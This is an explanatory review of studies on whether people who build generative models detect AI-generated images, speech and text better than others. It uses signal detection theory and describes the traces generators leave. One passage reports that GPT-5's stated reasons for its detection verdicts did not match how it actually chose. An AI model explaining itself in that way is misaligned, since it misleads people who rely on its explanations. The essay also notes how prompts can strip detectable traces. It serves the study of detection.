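# Does expertise in building generative models help people detect their outputs and errors?

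## The question, the people compared and how detection is scored

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of text, images or recordings and then produce new material of the same kind. ChatGPT writes prose, Midjourney makes pictures, and speech synthesisers imitate voices. As their output grows harder to tell from human work, somebody has to check it, and the people who build the models seem the natural choice. They have seen a great many outputs and know where the models tend to fail, so one would expect them to recognise generated material and notice its mistakes sooner than anyone else.

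The assumption is plausible, but it treats different kinds of expertise as one. Any advantage builders have might come from technical knowledge of how the model works or from having seen so much of its output. In the second case, a copywriter who uses a chatbot all day could do as well. Some mistakes can be detected only with knowledge of the subject, which a software engineer reading a medical report may not have.

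The answer matters because companies ask their own engineers to review what a model produces, hospitals expect radiologists to catch errors in machine-written reports, and regulators count on a competent human reviewer as a safeguard. Courts also need to recognise synthetic evidence, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) examines how well people and automatic detectors do this. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of one convincing fake in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

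Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, call hiring human experts to detect AI-generated text a viable strategy when the stakes are high and a verdict needs an explanation. Their "experts" were freelancers who often wrote and edited with chatbots, so the advice may not extend to people who build chatbots.

### Two tasks

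Origin detection means judging whether a person or a model made something. A picture editor does this when deciding whether an image of a flooded street came from a camera or a generative model. Error detection means finding what is false, unsafe or defective in an output. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to draft a brief already knows its origin, but still has to notice that one of the cited cases does not exist.

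Recognising generated material and finding errors in it can depend on entirely different evidence. The editor may succeed by spotting a trace, meaning any feature that differs between generated and human-made or recorded material, such as melted lettering on a shop sign. The invented case may carry no trace, since a false citation can have exactly the same form as a true one, and only a search or a knowledge of the law will expose it. A paragraph full of phrases that a chatbot often uses may be easy to recognise as generated and still be correct in every particular. A high score at telling photographs from generated pictures is therefore weak evidence that the same person would catch a wrong dosage.

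### Who counts as an expert

Five kinds of people matter for the comparison:

- Builders train, engineer or do research on generative models.
- Frequent users often work with the models but do not build them.
- Domain experts have training in the subject an output is about, as artists, radiologists, teachers and lawyers do.
- Forensic specialists establish for a living whether media are authentic.
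- Laypeople are study participants with none of these kinds of expertise.

Published studies seldom group people this way. In *Seeing is not always believing*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed 50 people 100 images each and split them by whether they had ever "played with" AI-generated content. The 27 who had scored 2.7 points higher than the others, and Lu and colleagues inferred that knowledge and experience play no significant role. But someone who had spent one afternoon with an image generator would count as experienced, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of casual use and has no bearing on people who build the models.

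A more detailed question about experience gives a different result. In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2024) asked 200 people how often they had used image generators, with the options "never", "once", "sometimes" and "regularly". Scores overlapped between "never" and "once", and between "sometimes" and "regularly", but there was a visible gap between "once" and "sometimes". The "played with" rule would have put people who had tried a generator once in the experienced group, diluting the difference.

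Other studies let participants rate their own expertise. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), an eye-tracking experiment, participants were "expert level" in generative AI if they chose 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used a public listening game in which the "experts" were players who rated their own IT skill 5 out of 5. A network administrator could honestly give that rating without having worked on synthetic voices.

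Job titles are more reliable, though they can also mislead. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 50 people divided into lay users, experts in computer vision and experts in detecting AI-generated images. Computer vision is the field that gets computers to interpret pictures, and a person can spend a career in it without training a generator, so vision experts are an imperfect stand-in for people who build generators. Liu and colleagues attribute the vision experts' advantage to long exposure to real images and do not cite knowledge of how fakes are made.

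The groups can also overlap. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts and sorted them twice, by experience of digital forensics and by how often they used generative AI. An analyst with years of forensic work who also uses a chatbot daily belongs to both groups, and the subgroups, with about ten people each, are too small to separate the two influences. The term *domain expert* is easier to apply. For example, *Organic or Diffused* (2024) compares how well artists and ordinary users tell human art from generated images.

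### Sensitivity and suspicion

Suppose a reviewer goes through a batch of generated and genuine items and flags whatever looks generated. The hit rate is the share of generated items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the reviewer flags. The same terms apply to error detection, with faulty and sound items in place of generated and genuine ones. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but also flags every genuine item.

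Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* presents it for uses that include baggage screening and reading medical scans. In this theory, everything a viewer notices about an item adds up to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the item is generated. The numbers for genuine items form a bell curve around a low value, and those for generated items form a bell curve of the same width around a higher value. Where the curves overlap, mistakes are unavoidable. The viewer sets a cut-off and flags every item above it.

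This picture separates two things that a plain score mixes up. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. Kamali and colleagues give the usual formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the point that has that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so Z(50%) is 0. Z(80%) is 0.84, Z(20%) is −0.84 and Z(95%) is 1.64. A d′ of zero means that the viewer cannot separate the two kinds of item at all. A negative c means a lean towards flagging, and a positive c a lean towards letting things pass. (Some texts, Landy's among them, also measure the cut-off from the centre of the lower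 curve, and on that scale an unbiased viewer does not score zero.)

Suppose two reviewers each see 100 generated and 100 genuine pictures. The first flags 80 of the generated pictures and 20 of the genuine ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, a c of 0 and an accuracy of 80%. The second flags 95 of the generated pictures and 50 of the genuine ones, which gives a d′ of 1.64, a c of −0.82 and an accuracy of 72.5%. Their d′ values are close because they are almost equally good at telling the pictures apart. The second reviewer catches 15 more generated pictures by flagging on weaker evidence, and so also wrongly flags 30 more genuine ones. Scoring only the generated pictures would make the second reviewer look better at detection.

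Müller and Choong compared their listeners with those in a 2021 study that used the same game. The hit rate on fake speech had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while the false-alarm rate on genuine speech had risen from 27.3% to 35.9%. They conclude that people are no worse at hearing the marks of synthesis and are only more suspicious of all speech. However, on the pooled rates, d′ fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, while c went from about 0 to −0.10. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as accusing more real speakers. Their hit rate did not rise, which suggests that fake and real speech had become harder to tell apart and that the added suspicion kept the hit rate up. The newer study used clips from 138 synthesis systems and the 2021 study used clips from 13, so the drop in d′ may not reflect any change in listeners' ability.

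A tendency to flag items is sometimes justified. As Landy points out, a false alarm at an airport delays a passenger, while a miss may lead to the loss of the aircraft, so a screener has reason to set a low criterion; the rarity of real threats is a reason to set a higher one. Because the right criterion depends on the job, sensitivity is the better measure of skill.

However, d′ assumes that a person's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from memory research that applies equally here. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 objects he has seen and wrongly claims to recognise 500 new ones. John gets 800 right and 150 wrong, so his d′ is much higher, at about 1.88 against Tim's 1.28. But when Tim becomes as cautious as John, he gets 850 right and only 100 wrong, which is better than John on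 both counts. Tim's d′ rises to about 2.3 although his memory has not changed. This can happen because his evidence does not fit the equal-width assumption. Researchers can address the problem by collecting confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms trade off at several cut-offs, or by changing the task to a choice between two items.

A smaller difficulty is that d′ is infinite for anyone who makes no errors, because Z(100%) is infinite. Two of the five frequent users whom Russell and colleagues tested sorted a batch of 60 articles, half of them generated, without error. One standard correction, which Landy describes, adds half an item to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes) and lowers their d′ to about 4.3.

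Many studies report only accuracy, which can depend on the mix of generated and genuine items. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the hit rate with the share of genuine items the reviewer correctly lets pass. The two measures are equal when half the items are generated, as in the example of the two reviewers, but can differ widely otherwise. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 193,779 of roughly 287,000 images shown were AI-made. Players were right 62% of the time, but answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The players' balanced accuracy was about 61%, compared with 50% for always answering "AI".

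### One item or two

Most of these experiments have people judge one item at a time, but others show a pair. In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021), viewers saw two faces side by side and had to pick one. The paired task is easier, so scores from the two designs are not directly comparable, even though guessing gives 50% in both.

This is because a pair gives the viewer two readings of the evidence, and the viewer only has to decide which is higher, without using a cut-off. If both readings have the same random scatter, sensitivity in the comparison is √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single judgement. The even-handed reviewer, who was right on 80% of single pictures, should therefore be right on about 88% of pairs. The suspicious reviewer should also reach about 88%, despite scoring only 72.5% on single pictures, because a general tendency to call pictures fake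 does not affect the choice between two of them.

The conversion is approximate. Landy notes that people often favour one position over the other, and Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, reports that the √2 rule sometimes fails when the task is to discriminate between two kinds of thing. The term "pair accuracy", used by Kamali and colleagues, can mislead because the score comes from single judgements. An analyst earned credit only by judging both a real photograph and its generated counterpart correctly, on separate occasions. That is harder than judging one image, and much harder than choosing between two. For oversight, the single judgement is usually the relevant test, since a suspect document rarely arrives with an authentic version for comparison.

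### How laypeople do

Any claim that expertise helps needs a baseline. The usual one is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024). It covered 56 papers and 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Because the interval includes 50%, the result is consistent with guessing. Accuracy was highest for audio (62%) and lowest for text (52%). These figures are now dated because they come from older generative models. A newer meta-analysis limited to still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), found above-chance accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies.

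The 62% from the Microsoft quiz comes from more than 12,500 people who played during one week of August 2024. Roca and colleagues aimed for a mixture of easy and difficult images, and players did best with people and worst with landscapes. The quiz collected no personal data, so the "lay" group is anyone who chose to play, and it may include a few people who build generative models. Roca and colleagues expect that viewers today would score lower, because generators have improved since.

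The choice of pictures can change baseline accuracy more than most kinds of expertise could. Pavão (2025) deliberately picked difficult cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and his 165 participants averaged 54%. Moeßner and Adel's participants, who were largely university-based, caught 80% of the generated images and wrongly flagged only 10% of the photographs. An expert group's score therefore means little without laypeople's results on the same items. Kamali and colleagues' intelligence analysts scored 72% before any training, ten points above the Microsoft players, but members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger pool from which the analysts' pictures came.

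## What traces generated outputs carry and what people can perceive

People can recognise a generated item by looking or listening only if the way the generator works leaves a trace in it. They can perceive some traces, such as a hand with six fingers or a phrase that chatbots overuse. Others show up only when a program measures the output, and even someone who knows all about them may be unable to see or hear them.

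### How image generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, is trained using two neural networks. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the procedure. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives training photographs and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is a photograph. Training alternates many times between adjusting the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate and adjusting the generator so that its pictures receive higher probabilities. Only the generator is needed afterwards.

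The generator enlarges a small grid of values in stages into a full picture. This enlargement, called upsampling, applies the same rule everywhere and can leave a faint, regular "checkerboard" pattern, as *S^2F-Net* (2026) describes. The pattern is easiest to find with a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into repeating waves, from broad to fine.

Some GAN traces are plainly visible. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found that most pictures from StyleGAN, a generator developed at their own company, NVIDIA, contained a blob resembling a water droplet. The blob was present inside the network even when it was not obvious in the finished picture. The team traced it to a step that rescales the values in each layer. Removing that step eliminated the droplets, and the team designed a replacement that did not produce them.

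Diffusion models, which largely replaced GANs, learn to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0, so the mixture contains less of the photograph and more noise. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, usually guided by a text prompt. The training objective has no separate term for the number of fingers on a hand or the direction of the light, which may be why otherwise convincing pictures still contain errors in these details.

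Many diffusion models save computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. In one design that Shirvani describes, an encoder reduces a picture of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours (196,608 numbers) to a 32 × 32 grid with four values per cell (4,096 numbers). A decoder then rebuilds the full picture, but fine random detail, such as the grain from a camera's sensor, is lost. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied photographs in which a diffusion model had replaced one area. The untouched areas had changed too, and passing through the encoder and decoder accounted for 97% of the change in their frequency pattern. People notice a little of this. The 153 viewers in the study were right 63.8% of the time when the change was present and 56.2% when it was absent.

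The decoder also leaves traces that people cannot see. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues found regular peaks in the Fourier transforms of pictures from every recent generator they examined, including Midjourney and DALL·E 3 (*Beyond Spectral Peaks*, 2025). A real photograph passed through such an encoder and decoder also acquires the peaks but looks the same. Ordinary JPEG compression can hide them. The traces also depend on the model's design, and some newer diffusion models work directly on pixels, without a decoder. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) compares the two designs and finds that one widely used decoder weakens changes in fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11.

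### Faults people can see in pictures

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted the visible faults of diffusion images into five categories. They drew on earlier research, online discussions and a public website where 50,444 people judged whether pictures were real. They also labelled the faults in 218 generated pictures that fewer than 80% of viewers had judged correctly. The percentages below are shares of those 218 pictures, each of which could have several kinds of fault.

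- Anatomical implausibilities (51%) include extra fingers, overlong necks and bodies that merge.
- Stylistic artifacts (39%) include waxy skin, a glossy or cinematic look, and parts of a picture that seem cut from different scenes.
- Functional implausibilities (59%) are objects that could not work or that people hold in unlikely ways, such as a guitar with slack strings. Garbled lettering belongs here too.
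- Violations of physics (9%) include shadows that point in different directions and reflections that do not match the scene.
- Sociocultural implausibilities (6%) are scenes that clash with custom or history, such as swimwear at a funeral.

About 61% of viewers' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional faults, although functional faults were the most common in the labelled pictures. The comparison is loose, because the comments also covered easy pictures and a language model sorted them. But the accuracy figures also suggest that functional faults are harder to notice. A third of the pictures with functional faults had accuracy scores between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical or stylistic faults. Accuracy on pictures with functional faults also improved most with a longer look, rising by 18 percentage points between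 a one-second view and unlimited time, against 11 points for the other two kinds. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues suggest that noticing functional faults takes close attention and familiarity with the object. If so, knowing about the object pictured, such as a guitar, would help more than knowing about diffusion models.

Overall, viewers correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. The website told them the right answer after each picture and did not ask about their expertise, so the figures are for a mixed public that was learning as it went. Selecting the pictures, which anyone who wants to deceive can also do, made them harder to recognise. The researchers had picked 450 pictures from more than 3,000, and when they later reran some of the same prompts without selecting, 84% of the new pictures were easier to recognise than the chosen ones.

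The pictures came from 2024 generators, and obvious faults have since become rarer. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker artifacts in pictures from two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. These generators can also produce convincing receipts, documents and web pages, where the remaining traces tend to be flaws in letter strokes, breaks in ruled lines and slight layout misalignments.

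### Speech

A common kind of text-to-speech system works in two stages. The first turns the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the voice has at each frequency over time. The spectrogram sets the timing and melody of the speech. The second stage, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

Mistakes in timing and melody are easier to hear. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) reviews detection methods that look for weaknesses in rhythm, pitch and emotional expression. Breathing can also reveal a synthetic voice. According to *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), most synthesis systems do not model breathing explicitly, so breaths may be missing or come at the wrong moment.

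The vocoder leaves subtler marks. *GRIDEX* (2026) lists smeared consonants and vowels, weakened formants (the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another) and an unnaturally smooth background where a recording would have faint noise. A listener might hear some of this as a dull or muffled voice, but a bad phone line also muffles voices. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), human annotators described some heavily compressed recordings of real people as "missing depth", and the automatic detectors tested wrongly classified them as synthetic because of the compression.

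### Text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. Both the selection rule and the training that shapes the probabilities can leave traces in the output.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared three selection rules using GPT-2, an early language model. Their "expert raters" were university students who had gone through ten examples as a group. On passages of 192 tokens, the students and an automatic detector were right this often:

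| How the next token was chosen | Students | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| From all tokens, according to probability | 71% | 79% |
| From the likeliest tokens that together hold 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| From the 40 likeliest tokens | 64% | 88% |

Restricting the model's choice to the 40 most likely tokens removes the unlikely words that lead to nonsense, which people notice. It also makes common words too frequent, which people rarely notice but a program can measure. The students saw only 50 generated passages of each kind, so small differences between their scores mean little, but they scored lowest on the same kind of text on which the machine scored highest.

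Other habits are easier to spot. After initial training, developers usually train a model further to give answers that human raters prefer. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a version of Meta's Llama model before and after this further training. Almost all the words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of chatbots were more frequent afterwards, and in an experiment people preferred texts that contained more of them. Each model also overuses its own set of words. *Antislop* (2025) reports that the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. Readers probably have reason to find the name suspicious only after reading many such stories.

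### Two routes to detection

People can recognize generated outputs from knowledge of the generator's habits or of the subject, and the two kinds of knowledge come from different experience. A reader who becomes suspicious at the name "Elara" is relying on knowledge of a generator's habits. A guitarist who notices slack strings in a picture knows how a real guitar looks, and could spot the fault without ever having seen a generated image.

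Liu and colleagues argue that knowledge of real images is more dependable than knowledge of generators, because generators keep changing while the regularities of the physical world do not. As evidence, they report that lay users became more accurate when they could see real reference images. This shows that comparison helps, but not that experts rely on it when they have no reference. Computer vision experts may also have seen many generated images at work. Real images are not entirely stable either. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues point out that many genuine portraits are retouched, which makes them harder to tell from generated ones.

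Any benefit that building generators brings to either route is still hypothetical. It plausibly helps most with recognizing a generator's habits, because builders see many raw outputs, including unpublished failures, and know which step is likely to cause which fault. The engineers who traced the droplets could also look inside the network, where a droplet was present even if it wasn't visible in the picture. But such knowledge goes out of date, sometimes because builders use it to fix the fault. A person who had learned to look for droplets would have found none in the redesigned generator. Raw outputs may also be poor practice for judging the selected pictures that circulate online. And a builder who knows that a decoder leaves regular peaks still can't see them without software, so this knowledge is of little use in an experiment that only allows looking.

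Building models probably helps less with the other route, which depends on knowing what the real subject is like. Preparing training data can mean looking at many photographs or listening to many recordings, which might sharpen a builder's sense of what is normal, but it does not teach anyone how a violinist holds a bow or what a healthy lung looks like on a scan. If this reasoning is right, builders should have their clearest advantage on recent, unselected output from models they know, and domain experts should do better when the error is in the subject matter.

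### Information present and information used

When someone fails to recognise a generated text, either the text carried no usable trace of its origin or the reader missed one that was there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (*Beyond pass or fail*, 2026) designed an experiment to tell these cases apart. They use *encoding* for the information about origin that a text contains, *readout* for what a reader extracts from it, and *meta-readout* for how well the reader can explain their judgement of its origin.

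The texts were answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. Each participant read one story and two correct answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half were asked to pick the AI's answer and half the human's, and all then explained their choice. The GPT-4 comparison had 1,904 participants and the GPT-5 comparison had 1,920, all recruited online. They did not need relevant expertise, but they reported how often they used chatbots.

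To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. They then used these features to fit two logistic regressions, simple statistical models that give each feature a weight. The first predicted which answer in a pair was human. The second predicted which answer participants would choose, so its weights show which features they relied on. The *alignment* between the two sets of weights is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if participants weighted the features exactly in proportion to their real value as clues, 0 if there was no relation and −1 if the proportions were right but every sign was reversed.

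| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: accuracy of the simple model | 0.983 | 0.925 |
| Readers' d′ when picking the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Readers' d′ when picking the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Alignment when picking the AI's answer | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Alignment when picking the human's answer | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The texts carried slightly less information about their source with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, but readers' sensitivity fell by almost half in one task and by three quarters in the other. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, while GPT-5's were not and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Readers still treated length as a clue and made little use of punctuation or typing errors. GPT-5 reached a d′ above 2 on the same task, which confirms that the texts still contained plenty of usable information.

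The d′ values can be compared within this experiment but not with those from other studies, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers from only eight judgements per task. With the usual correction for perfect scores, no pair could score above about 2.56. The comparison between readers and the statistical model was also uneven, since the model had learned from labelled examples and each reader had one attempt without feedback. The gap therefore shows how much untrained readers leave unused, but not how much of that they could learn to use.

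Zhao and colleagues compared people who used chatbots at least a few times a week with those who used them less. Frequent users had higher sensitivity in only one of the four conditions, in which they had to pick out GPT-5's answer. In that condition they had stopped relying on length and gave weight to punctuation and typing errors, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that exposure helps people update the clues they use. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Frequent users had no advantage when asked to pick out the human answer, even though, with two answers on the screen, identifying one also identifies the other.

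Meta-readout matters because people often want a reason along with a verdict. For the GPT-4 texts, the reasons readers gave matched the weights behind their choices fairly well, with an alignment of about 0.63. GPT-5 detected AI text better than the readers did, but its alignment was only about 0.30. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI but weighted detail as a sign of a human author when choosing. A good detector may therefore give an inaccurate account of how it reached a verdict, and human experts' explanations also need to be checked against their choices.

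### The limit on expertise

Expertise can improve readout, but it cannot supply a trace that is absent. Nebioglu and colleagues use a standard formula for the limit. When half the items are generated, the best accuracy that anyone can reach is

½ + ½ TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any rule for flagging items could achieve. If that gap is 20 percentage points and half the items are generated, nobody can be right more than 60% of the time, whatever their training. If it is zero, nobody can do better than chance.

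The limit on detection accuracy for the GPT-5 answers was far above what readers achieved, so a skilled reader had room to do better. The limit for a small, heavily compressed picture may be close to chance. So when builders score no higher than laypeople in a study, that result alone doesn't show whether they lack special skill or the items carried too few traces for skill to help. Knowing whether any person or program did well on the same items helps to distinguish these explanations.

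The limit applies only when people judge from the item alone. Network Rail could send someone to look at the damaged bridge in Lancaster, so it did not need to find a trace in the picture.

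## How people who build or study generative models perform

Few experiments recruit people because they build generative models. The closest evidence comes from laboratories that study machine-written text and use their own members as judges. These members score well, but no outsiders judged the same texts, so it is hard to tell how much their work explains their scores. Experiments with images, conversations and speech do include laypeople, but the experts in them do work less closely related to building models.

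### Language-model researchers reading text

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, wanted to know how well skilled readers can detect machine-written text at best. They tested 19 people in-house who all worked on large language models (LLMs): six final-year undergraduates, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. Each read texts in their native language. Their research makes most of them builders in the broad sense. The undergraduates had also spent a year or two researching how to detect machine-written text, so they had practised the skill being tested.

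The texts came from 16 collections in nine languages, including news, student essays, encyclopaedia articles and answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Eleven models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among them, wrote the counterparts. Over 8,778 items the readers averaged 87.6%, but scores in the individual settings ran from guessing to perfect. A selection:

| Texts | Readers | Task | Accuracy |
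|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets | One undergraduate | Judge a single text | 50.1% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia articles | One undergraduate | Pick the human text from a pair | 50.7% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia articles | Two master's students | Pick the human text from a pair | 79.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | One doctoral student | Judge a single text | 80.0% |
| Japanese news | One doctoral student, one postdoc | Pick the human text from a pair | 86.4% |
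| Chinese student essays | One doctoral student, two postdocs | Judge both texts in a pair | 97.0% |
| Chinese answers on Zhihu (against GPT-4o) | Five people | Pick the human text from a pair | 99.6% |
| English reviews of research papers | One undergraduate | Pick the human text from a pair | 99.8% |
| Russian news | One doctoral student | Pick the human text from a pair | 100% |

The headline average weights every setting equally, so 100 Arabic summaries count as much as 1,000 Arabic news articles. Weighting the settings by their number of items lowers the average to about 85%. Most settings also had only one reader, so one doctoral student's perfect score on Russian news, for example, is weak evidence about how other doctoral students would perform.

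The use of pairs matters more, because in most settings one text was certain to be human and the reader only had to pick it. By the √2 rule, the researchers' average is roughly equivalent to 80% accuracy on single texts. Only two settings used single texts, with scores of 50.1% and 80.0%.

Still, the format cannot fully explain the high scores. In one set of Chinese student essays, either text in a pair could be human or generated, so readers had to classify both correctly, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The three readers scored 96%, 96% and 99%.

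At the other end, the student who read the Arabic tweets could barely tell human from machine. Two thirds of the tweets came from models, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The scores for the separate dialects imply a hit rate of about 43% and a false-alarm rate of about 36%, or a d′ of roughly 0.2. The student caught only 15% of the tweets GPT-4o wrote in Levantine dialect. The texts were very short and the student had to judge four dialects, so the failure may have had more to do with Arabic than with language models. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor scores on Wikipedia articles to training, which includes so much of Wikipedia that models imitate it closely. That would lower the best score any reader could achieve, expert or not.

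Wang and colleagues did not test laypeople, who might have done as well on the easy texts, because some of the traces the study's readers reported do not seem to require much expertise. Generated texts often contained bullet points and the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for formatting, while the human texts were mostly plain blocks of prose, partly because of how people had collected and converted them. Weaker models sometimes put Chinese or Korean words into a Japanese answer. More subtly, the generated texts gave few names, dates or places, missed cultural and religious nuances, and varied little in length, structure or mood.

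An older comparison suggests that people need some experience to use such traces. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues in which eight experts averaged above 90% at recognising ChatGPT's answers, while nine laypeople scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. But those experts were frequent users of language models, so their advantage may not have come from research or engineering. The two freelancers who made no errors in Russell and colleagues' test did not build generative models.

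Subject knowledge may have helped too. An undergraduate scored 99.8% on the English reviews, which were summaries that accompany decisions on papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and so came from the student's own field. A reader from outside machine learning might find the human reviews just as formulaic as the generated ones.

After the first test, the readers wrote new prompts to remove the differences they had noticed, asking the models to include specific details, avoid bullet points and set phrases, and vary the length and mood of their texts. The same people then judged the new output on 13 of the collections, and their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Even this may overstate their ability, because the human text in each pair had not changed and they could have remembered some of it. Some habits survived the new prompts, such as the sequence "firstly, then, moreover,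 finally" in Chinese essays, and Arabic tweets now ended in irrelevant hashtags.

So these researchers were mostly recognising how models write by default. This skill is useful for catching a student who pastes in a chatbot's first answer. It is much less useful against someone who knows what researchers look for, and people who build models are well placed to know this.

### An earlier test with single texts

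*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier, smaller test that used single texts instead of pairs. Six people trained in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to handle human language, judged texts of which about half were by ChatGPT. They were right on 77% of answers from the discussion site Reddit, and four of them were right on 72% of abstracts of scientific papers. A reader with no bias toward either answer who gets 77% of single texts right should get about 85% of pairs right. That is close to the average in the 2025 experiment, so the higher figure in that experiment is not evidence that researchers had become better at detection.

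Individual scores on the Reddit answers ranged from 41% to 94%. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues think understanding how language models generate text explains some of the spread. They note that the best reader knew the mechanisms very well, and they compare readers who shared a native language. One Chinese speaker scored 94% and another 76%. Of the two Russian speakers, the one more familiar with the mechanisms scored 94% and the other 88%.

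This is close to the hypothesis that builders have an advantage, but the data are too weak to support it. Each person judged only 16 or 17 Reddit answers. The Russian speakers' scores differed by one text, and the Chinese speakers' by two. On the abstracts, the Chinese speakers' scores differed by five texts out of 25. However, the researchers did not measure anyone's understanding of the models beforehand, so knowing the scores may have influenced their recollection of who understood the models well.

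A program trained on similar texts classified at least 99.6% of the texts correctly, so they contained ample evidence of their origin. Six people with a professional interest in language models failed to use much of that evidence.

### Vision experts looking at images

Liu and colleagues directly compared laypeople with computer vision experts, who were not necessarily builders of generative models, at detecting generated images. The 50 participants saw pictures from 27 generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, and could not use any tools. Laypeople scored 76.9% and the experts 88.3%, so the experts made about half as many errors. Specialists in detecting generated images apparently did better still. Liu and colleagues give no figure for them in the text, but treat their performance as the human limit, which the team's own detection program approached with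 a score of 89.6%.

This is the largest expert advantage in any of the experiments on people who study or build models, but it is hard to know how far to trust it because Liu and colleagues do not state how many of the 50 belonged to each group. If only five were vision experts, for example, one exceptional observer could change the group's score by a couple of points.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Liu and colleagues call them balanced accuracy, which requires genuine photographs as well as generated pictures, but they describe a test set of generated pictures only. One automatic detector also scored just 0.2% on the pictures from one generator. If that were balanced accuracy, the detector would have got nearly every photograph wrong as well. A hit rate, the share of generated pictures correctly flagged, would be that low for any detector that hardly ever flags anything.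 The program's 89.6%, the average of its scores on the 27 generators, is therefore almost certainly a hit rate. The human scores, which Liu and colleagues compare with it directly, may be hit rates too.

If the figures are hit rates, the experts may only have been readier to call a picture fake. Lowering the cut-off by a little under half a standard deviation raises the hit rate from 76.9% to 88.3% with no gain in sensitivity. If the figures really are balanced accuracy, the experts' advantage is substantial. Assuming neither group was biased towards answering "real" or "fake", the experts' d′ would be about 2.4, against 1.5 for the other group. Publishing the two groups' false-alarm rates would show which interpretation is correct.

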